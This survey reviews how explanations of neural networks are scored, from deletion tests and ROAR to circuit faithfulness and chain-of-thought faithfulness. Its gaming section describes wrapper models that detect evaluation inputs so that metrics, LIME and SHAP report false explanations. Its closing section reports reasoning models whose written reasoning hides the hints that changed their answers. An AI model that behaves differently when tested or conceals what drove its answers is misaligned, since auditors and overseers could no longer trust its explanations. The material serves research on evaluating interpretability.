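Picard and colleagues measured how unusual the edited images were by comparing the network's activations with those for real images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion ranked methods more consistently across baselines, but Picard and colleagues think this is because it favours whichever method makes the image recognisable again fastest. They also found that baselines that removed more information produced stranger images. Most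 baselines were not neutral, since the network confidently named a class when the image contained only the baseline.

A generative model could fill each gap with realistic content, but this can hide the cause of the network's answer. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap marks the snow. When the metric deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the picture, so the network's answer stays the same and the correct heatmap gets no credit.

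### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed another way out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, ROAR, is short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Remove a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels from each image.
3. Train a new model on the altered images, five times over, to average out chance.
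4. Measure how far accuracy on the altered test images has fallen.

The new model was trained on inputs with gaps, so gaps alone should not lower its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the missing pixels must have carried useful information. In a test on artificial data, accuracy held steady until the procedure had removed 75% of the features and began to remove informative ones.

Some explanation methods do poorly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs. For Integrated Gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

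*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) points out a drawback of retraining, which is that the new model is not the one that needed explaining. In the earlier loan data, everyone in the north earns 50 and repays, and everyone in the south earns 30 and doesn't. If a model uses only income, a correct explanation ranks income first. But if we remove income and retrain, the new model will learn to use postcode and be just as accurate. ROAR then gives the correct explanation the same score as one that ranks an irrelevant feature first.

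Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features are removed, and Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can mislead when features are strongly correlated. ROAR measures how an intervention on the training data changes what a new model can learn, so its results are closer to ground truth about the data than about the original model.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap marks a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the retrained model can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so the heatmap scores poorly. Rong and colleagues identified this problem in 2022 and proposed ROAD, which avoids retraining. As *Smaller is Better* (2025) describes, ROAD fills each gap by noisy linear imputation, which estimates the missing pixels from those around them and adds some noise.

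*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry heatmaps. The 2021 study of small photographs had already found a case of this. Its own method did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and the gap closed when the researchers smoothed its maps. The improvement can't have come from a better understanding of the model, because smoothing a map adds no knowledge of it.

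### Newer corrections

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) sought a compromise between editing inputs and training new models. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed. To score an explanation, they then remove a random selection of its top-ranked features, never taking out a larger share of the input than in fine-tuning. Because the parts removed in fine-tuning don't depend on any explanation, they can't reveal its content to the model, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used to score every explanation method.

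To check the metric, the team needed explanations with a known order of quality, so they took heatmaps from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise. A sound metric should rank less noisy heatmaps as better. In the table, −1 means that the metric ranked the six versions correctly, and +1 means that it ranked them in exactly the reverse order. The columns give the dataset and the method that produced the heatmaps.

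| Metric | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | CIFAR-100, GradCAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | +0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | +0.99 | −0.83 | +0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | +0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR's +0.99 is startling because it means that ROAR consistently ranked noise above the heatmap. In the third row, removing fewer features at a time solved most of the problem, even without fine-tuning. All four metrics got the order right on these datasets when they kept the top-ranked features and removed the others, so the failures are specific to removing important features.

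Telling a heatmap from a noisy version of itself is easier than telling two good methods apart. The fine-tuned copy of the model also still differs from the original. If income is sometimes missing during fine-tuning, the copy of the loan model can learn to use postcode instead, as a retrained model would.

Picard and colleagues change the baseline rather than the model. For each network, they search for an image that sets the activations in the second-to-last layer to zero, so that the network receives no evidence for any class. These images removed more information than the usual baselines while staying closer to normal. However, the search may not find the best image, and a better baseline doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

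*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (November 2026) takes a third approach, regenerating the input while leaving the model unchanged, to estimate Goyal and colleagues' causal concept effect. It also deletes the same number of randomly chosen items, which is a useful control because if those deletions changed the output just as much, there would be no reason to credit the explanation. The result still depends on the generator, which may accidentally change other things in the input, as programs that rewrite texts sometimes do.

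### Checking that an explanation depends on the model

Another kind of test changes the model rather than the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and Picard and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. In the second, the researcher trains another network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything about the classes, and compares the two networks' heatmaps.

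A heatmap that looks the same after its model's weights have been randomised can hardly be describing what the model had learned. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when researchers randomised the network's upper layers. The heatmaps traced the edges of objects. People had found them convincing because they showed the object clearly, but an edge detector can do that without any classifier.

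Even a method that gives random scores every time will pass the randomisation test, because it will produce a different map for the randomised model. Failing doesn't always prove a fault either. Akhavan Rahnama notes that the test assumes a correct explanation of the randomised model must be substantially different. But suppose the image is a white digit on a black background, and black is the baseline value. A method that measures each pixel's difference from the baseline will correctly give the background pixels zero, whatever the model's weights are. Both maps will then show the digit, and a crude measure of similarity may count that as failure.

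Yeh and colleagues' other metric, sensitivity, tests for stability instead. It is the largest change in the explanation, φ, when the input moves by no more than a distance r:

sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y within r of x.

Low sensitivity is supposed to be good, since people may distrust an explanation that changes when the input hardly does. But a method that gives every input the same scores has zero sensitivity, the lowest possible value. Yeh and colleagues call this explanation vacuous and use sensitivity only together with infidelity. The randomisation tests intervene on the weights and sensitivity intervenes on the input, but both measure the change in the explanation rather than a feature's effect on the output.

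### Scoring counterfactual explanations

Moraffah and colleagues collected the usual metrics for counterfactual explanations, most of which came from two research teams. They describe validity only in words, and the first row of the table gives a common way to compute it. Here x is the original input and x′ is the suggested one.

| Property | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | share of suggestions for which f(x′) is the wanted output | higher |
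| Sparsity | number of features changed, or β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² | lower |
| Proximity | −(1/k) Σ dist(x′ᵢ, x) | higher |
| Diversity | (1/k²) Σ dist(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ), over all pairs | higher |
| Closeness to the data | ‖x′ − A(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − B(x′)‖² + ε) | lower |

In the second row, δ is the change x′ − x. The formula adds β times the total size of the changes to the sum of their squares. In the next two rows, k is the number of suggestions. The distance for a numerical feature is the size of the change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values usually vary. This stops a change of £1,000 from counting as a thousand times larger than a change of one year. For a categorical feature such as postcode, the distance is 1 if the value differs and 0 if it doesn't.

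The last row uses two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. A is trained on cases with the wanted output, and B on cases with the original output. The small number ε prevents division by zero. An autoencoder is best at reconstructing inputs similar to its training data. If the reconstruction error for a suggestion is 2 with A and 8 with B, the score is about 0.25, so the suggestion looks more like an approved application than a refused one.

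Some of these properties conflict. The nearest suggestions tend to resemble each other, so a set with good proximity will often have poor diversity. The diversity score also depends on the number of suggestions, k, because the formula divides by k² although there are only k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Two suggestions that are 1 apart score 0.25, while four suggestions that are all 1 apart score 0.375, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

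Validity is the only property in the table that tests a causal claim. It checks what the model does when we set its inputs to the suggested values, which takes one run per suggestion. The other properties describe how large, varied or typical the suggestions are, and cannot show that an explanation misdescribes the model.

### When the best-scoring advice fails

Validity covers the model but not the applicant's life. Suppose another bank also takes account of how long people have been in their job, and lends to anyone with a score of at least 22:

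f = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings + 0.5 × years in job.

An applicant with an income of 30, savings of 10 and six years in her job scores 15 + 3 + 3 = 21 and is refused. Her employer won't pay more, so she can raise her income only by changing employers, which would reset her years in the job to zero. The table compares three suggestions. The distances are averaged over the three features and assume median absolute deviations of 10 for income, 5 for savings and 3 for years in the job.

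| Suggestion | Features changed | Distance | Score the suggestion promises | Score if she acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 32 | 1 | 0.07 | 22 | 19, refused |
| Savings of 14 | 1 | 0.27 | 22.2 | 22.2, approved |
| Income of 38 in a new job | 2 | 0.93 | 22 | 22, approved |

The first suggestion is valid, changes only one feature and is by far the nearest. If she follows it, she will lose the three points for her years in the job, gain one for her income and end up worse off. The third suggestion accounts for the lost points and works, but it scores worst on sparsity and proximity.

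Measuring closeness to the data doesn't reveal that this applicant can't get from her current situation to the suggested one. Many people may earn 32 and have been in their job for six years, so the suggested application looks normal.

"With an income of 32 you would have been approved" is still true if it means that the model would have approved a form with that number on it, but false as the bank's advice to the applicant. To distinguish these two readings, a metric would need a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances, including how changing jobs affects years in the job. Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that the field should put its effort into finding such causal models. That would help with the loan, where a loan officer could name the few important links, but finding a causal model for a photograph or a CV is much harder.

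### Gaming the metrics

Once people compete on a metric, they may find ways to raise it without improving anything. Hsia and colleagues showed how easily this can happen with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both metrics run the model on fragments of text, and fragments are easy to recognise. The team trained a detector to tell whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words or had lost them, then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier:

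- If the text is complete, return the classifier's usual answer.
- If it contains only the highlighted words, give the original answer with 100% confidence.
- If the highlighted words are missing, give the original answer a probability of zero.

On complete film reviews, the predictions and the explanations were the same as before. Comprehensiveness rose enormously.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
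|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random words easily beat every genuine method without it.

Training a model on fragments doesn't necessarily prevent this. EVAL-X, another set of metrics, judges explanations with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. Hsia and colleagues gamed it by looking only at the classifier's answer and highlighting the ten words in the review most typical of that answer. The judging model could then recover the right label about 84% of the time, which was enough to pass, even though the highlights did not depend on how the classifier had reached its answer.

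The wrapper works only for someone who controls the model. It is a risk for a leaderboard to which people submit their own models, but not for a researcher who compares LIME and SHAP on the same unmodified classifier. The EVAL-X trick is a wider risk because it requires control of only the explanation.

A company that wants to hide how its model makes decisions can design the model to mislead explanation methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020), which Hsia and colleagues summarise, presents models built for this purpose. LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered inputs, which a wrapper around the model can detect. For example, a lender's model could approve real applicants only if they live in the north, but approve any artificial input with savings of at least 10. LIME runs the model mostly on artificial inputs, so it reports that savings decide the outcome.

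A deletion test would support this false explanation. Suppose a northern applicant with savings of 20 gets a loan. The model rejects the application if savings are set to zero, but approves it if the postcode is blanked out, because savings are still 20. Both edited applications are artificial inputs, and the metric fails because it has the same weakness as the method it is meant to check. An auditor could expose the lender by submitting two complete, realistic applications that differ only in postcode.

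### What a bad score can rule out

The argument for proxy metrics is that they take little compute and are repeatable, and that a bad explanation should at least fail them. The claims about compute and repeatability are mostly true. Deletion needs one run of the model for each step, and anyone with the same model, inputs and baseline will get the same curve. ROAR is the exception because it takes much more compute. Comparing ten methods at five levels of removal, with five training runs each, means training 250 models.

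A poor score does not necessarily rule out an explanation. Akhavan Rahnama gives the example of a photograph of a small blue bird. LIME correctly marks the bird's body, but when the researcher deletes it, the network still classifies the image as a bird. This lowers LIME's score on the deletion test, but the network may be responding badly to an image with a hole in it. In the four-feature example, the ranking by slope ordered the features correctly by slope but still lost to its rival when the baseline was zero.

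A poor score is strong evidence against an explanation only if the metric measures the quantity the explanation reports, uses the same baseline, and tests the model on inputs it can handle. Validity comes closest to meeting these conditions because the explanation specifies which input to try. Some attributions can be tested in the same way. For example, changing only the postcode is enough to refute the claim that the first bank's loan scorer refused someone because of where they live.

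## Proxy metrics for explanations of internal mechanisms

Researchers score explanations of a network's inner workings much as they score feature attributions, by overwriting values and measuring how the output changes. Here the values are activations, which internal components produce for a given input. Researchers don't need to know the mechanism in advance, so they can compute these scores for any model whose activations they can access.

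### Patching and ablation

Activation patching overwrites a component's activation with the value it had on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one.
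3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If the answer changes, the component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is.

To remove a component's contribution, researchers have to choose a value to replace its output. Suppose a component outputs 11 on half the prompts and 9 on the other half, and later layers rely on the output being near 10.

| Ablation | Replacement | In the example | What is lost |
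|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Everything, including the steady value of 10 |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of prompts | 10 | The difference between prompts |
| Resampled | The value from another prompt | 9 or 11 | The link between the difference and the current prompt |

If an activation usually varies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero (zero ablation) can disrupt the network even when that variation doesn't matter. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) consider mean and resampled ablation more principled because these methods keep activations closer to their usual values.

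### Scoring a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed the three standard criteria for a circuit. The paper studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units in attention layers that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to reduce attention to "John", and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

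To measure performance, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds the model gives to the right name over the wrong one. The full model averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the heads in X are left to work normally. The other heads undergo mean ablation, with averages taken from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The criteria are:

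- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large, so no component is superfluous.

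Completeness is needed because networks contain redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A proposed circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if that sub-circuit is removed from both the proposed circuit and the model, the proposed circuit is empty, while the model can still do the task with the other.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over their role.

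The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, which means it recovered 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1, so it would rank higher on faithfulness alone, even though it left out known parts of the mechanism.

A full test of completeness would try every subset K of the circuit's 26 heads, about 67 million in all. Randomly chosen subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small differences. But a search for the worst case, which built up K one component at a time, found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. The circuit therefore fails Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. It does better on minimality, although the threshold is low. Each component changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference for at least one choice of K.

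These scores also don't measure the role of the MLP layers, which the experiment left intact. The model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

### Scoring an algorithm

A faithful circuit shows where a computation happens but not what each part computes. Researchers test claims about the algorithm with a score called interchange intervention accuracy. Two different algorithms both fitted the small XOR network by this score.

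Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c. Someone claims that it first computes S = a + b, which one component stores, and then adds c. To test the claim, an evaluator runs the network on a base input of 2, 3, 4, but gives the component the value it had on a source input of 1, 6, 5. If the claim is right, S changes from 5 to 7, and the output should be 7 + 4 = 11.

| What the component stores | Value on base | Value on source | Output after the swap |
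|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 5 | 7 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 7 | 11 | 2 + 11 = 13 |
| Something the network never uses | – | – | 9 |

All three networks add correctly when nobody intervenes, so their ordinary outputs can't tell them apart. Only the first gives 11. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that a network passes:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ [ 1 if network(base, component ← its value on source) = algorithm(base, S ← its value on source), otherwise 0 ],

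where N is the number of pairs of inputs.

Some tests are too easy. If a + b is the same for both inputs, the predicted output doesn't change, and even an unused component passes. With random digits from 0 to 9, this happens in about 7% of input pairs, so a score has to be well above 7% to count as evidence for the explanation.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis in more detail. A component's output usually influences the answer along several paths, and overwriting it affects all of them at once. Causal scrubbing treats each path from input to output separately. The researcher replaces the activations on each path with activations from other inputs that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. In the addition example, the researcher could replace the component's value for 2 + 3 with its value for 1 + 4. If the output gets worse,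 the hypothesis has left something out. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the approach is often impractical. GPT-2 small has 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, even if each of its 24 attention and MLP layers counts as a single component.

### When the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit from Wang and colleagues with small changes to the method. They found that:

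- ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially
- resampled ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads
- ablating heads at every word, and not only at the words where the circuit didn't include them, lowered the score
- computing the mean from a larger set of sentences raised it.

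The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim ablates connections at specific words. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit put the right name ahead of the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model did.

Even the order of averaging and taking percentages affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a substantially higher score.

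The circuit's score also varied widely across individual prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. An average can hide such large failures, because a circuit that is far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others can still score close to 100% overall.

Even when a network's mechanism is known, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with the Tracr network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each token's position to the averaging layer. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling from another text, which leaves them unchanged. An earlier comparison had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for three search methods based on resampling, and none of them recovered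 it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the answer and had all three methods work with connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

The choice of ablation therefore affects what the experiment tests. For GPT-2 small, mean ablation tests how the model picks the right name, given that it will output a name, while zero ablation also tests how it comes to output a name.

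On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients does best on average, according to Makou and colleagues. This result is useful to someone choosing a search method, but the ranking could change with another kind of ablation.

### Patches that open a new pathway

A network may spread a piece of information, such as which name came first, over many neurons. Researchers therefore also patch along a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and leave everything else unchanged. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can have the intended effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

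Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant because its value is always 0.

We now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The patch sets h₁ + h₂ to 5, its value in the other run, and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patched direction seems to store the input, but the output changed because the patch activated the dormant second unit. The third unit, which carries the signal, stayed at 1.

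Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched for a direction that encodes the position of the names, both in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

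| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that has no effect on the output by itself, like h₁. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an illusion and the residual stream result a success.

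In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Patching h₃ from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The direction of h₃ also has a disconnected part, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

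Wu and colleagues also consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, not an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had argued that preference is the better measure, because a model may combine several signals, each too weak to change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues reply that preference can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it has halved, but the model still gives the same answer.

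Both sides agree about what the patches do to the network but disagree about whether a direction that can control the output must also be one the network normally uses. The three-unit network shows that it need not be. For the MLP layer, the best evidence is in the first row of the table. If the layer normally passed on the position of the names, patching the whole layer should have weakened the preference for the right name, but it did not. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely.

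### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A trained direction is one kind of mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. The more flexible the mapping, the easier it is to get a high score. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three neurons and adds them in a single step. No neuron stores a + b, so swapping single neurons won't support the claim that the network adds in two steps. But a linear mapping can treat the sum of the first two neurons as one variable and their difference as another. For the inputs above, changing the sum from 5 to 7 and keeping the difference at −1 sets the two neurons to 3 and 4. The output is then 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, which matches the two-step algorithm. The same method would also work for b + c.

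Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if the mapping can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer's activations can be set to produce any output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. The first assumption makes the result possible because, if the activations still contain everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful mapping can do the computation itself.

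The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used the Pythia language models and a simple algorithm for the task with Mary and John. With non-linear mappings, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They measured this on held-out examples, so the mappings had not merely memorised their training data. With linear mappings, accuracy came close to 100% only for the fully trained model.

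In practice, non-linear mappings did not fit every algorithm. In a task with yes-or-no answers, one of the three algorithms tested stayed near 50% accuracy, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping was too small.

Allowing only linear mappings would make the score more informative, but they would miss information that some networks seem to store non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the mapping should be.

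### High scores for untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, can also score well when trained on random networks. To score a feature, researchers ask one language model to describe what activates it, then test how well a language model can use the description to recognise where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models before and after randomising the models' weights. The scores were similar for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions of the smallest model scored lower.

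As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the metric does measure something. In random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a handful of them. An explanation such as "this feature responds to the word 'the'" can be accurate, but it describes a property of the text rather than anything the model has learned. In trained models, features in later layers depended less on single tokens, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Joshi and colleagues also note that predicting when a feature is active doesn't show that it affects the output.

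*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

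The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even random weights give different words different activations, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

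### One mechanism or several

Circuit scores can also mislead researchers about how many mechanisms a model has. Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits that had different connections but did the same job, and the same was true of circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects.

They also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A score for the larger set is not evidence for the smaller circuit the researchers describe.

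Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found the opposite error, in which one circuit contains two mechanisms. They scored circuits by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than having no circuit. One task was addition. The other was to read which object is in which lettered box, then name the object in one of the boxes. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on held-out prompts.

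| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from the separate circuits: 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks.

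A model may also use separate mechanisms for variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by asking about the first or the eighth object in a list, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested the circuits on each other's prompts. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. The 7 pairs are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way result could also mean that one mechanism includes the other. The box task accounted for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the proportions may not hold for other tasks.

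Both studies base their conclusions on running each circuit on the other circuit's prompts. In each case, comparing the circuits' connections or relying on a single faithfulness score would have given the wrong answer.

### Controls

No standard set of controls exists yet. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems. Researchers have proposed several checks, each of which addresses a different failure.

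The simplest check is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same structure and random weights, which shows how much of a score comes from training. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the non-linear mappings scored 100% on both random and trained networks, so that score is no evidence of what the model learned. The linear mappings were more informative because they scored much higher after training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, for probes, this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Randomising only part of a network tests what training added to that part. If the score stays high when the later layers are randomised and the trained word representations are kept, training the later layers may have added nothing to the score.

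Significance tests guard against chance results, as long as they account for the number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues developed such tests for circuits in 2024, and Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both necessary and sufficient. But a significance test can't distinguish between two explanations that fit equally well on every prompt, even with more prompts of the same kind.

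Restricting the mapping or the size of the circuit reduces the number of explanations that fit. Researchers can also report the score at several levels of flexibility, as Sutter and colleagues did, to show how much the result depends on the mapping. These restrictions don't help when the network really contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions for such cases, like the test in which Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads and discovered the backups.

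Testing on held-out inputs shows whether a trained mapping generalizes. In one experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the other fact's answer. Testing on held-out inputs of the same kind is still a weak check, because the mappings for random networks passed it.

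A harder check is to use the explanation to predict what the model will do on a new kind of input. According to the circuit Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which name appears twice, so it should struggle when both names do. To test this, they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these texts without knowing the circuit.

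## Proxy metrics for explanations that language models write

A language model's stated reason for a decision, such as "I refused because the savings are too low", implies that higher savings would have made a refusal less likely. Some models write their reasons after answering, so those reasons cannot have caused the answer. Others write out their reasoning first, which is known as a chain of thought. This reasoning can cause the answer because the model takes it as input when producing the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it.

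In most tests of these claims, researchers change the model's input text and observe its output, so they can test models whose weights are secret.

### Inserting a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test of this kind on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights:

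1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Calculate the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Across 10,276 such cases, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found much lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own rate for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, probably because the hints were more explicit and the judge was more lenient, and possibly because the model had changed.

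The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to other language models. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Switching to the second method also moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

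Which text counts as the explanation also matters. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

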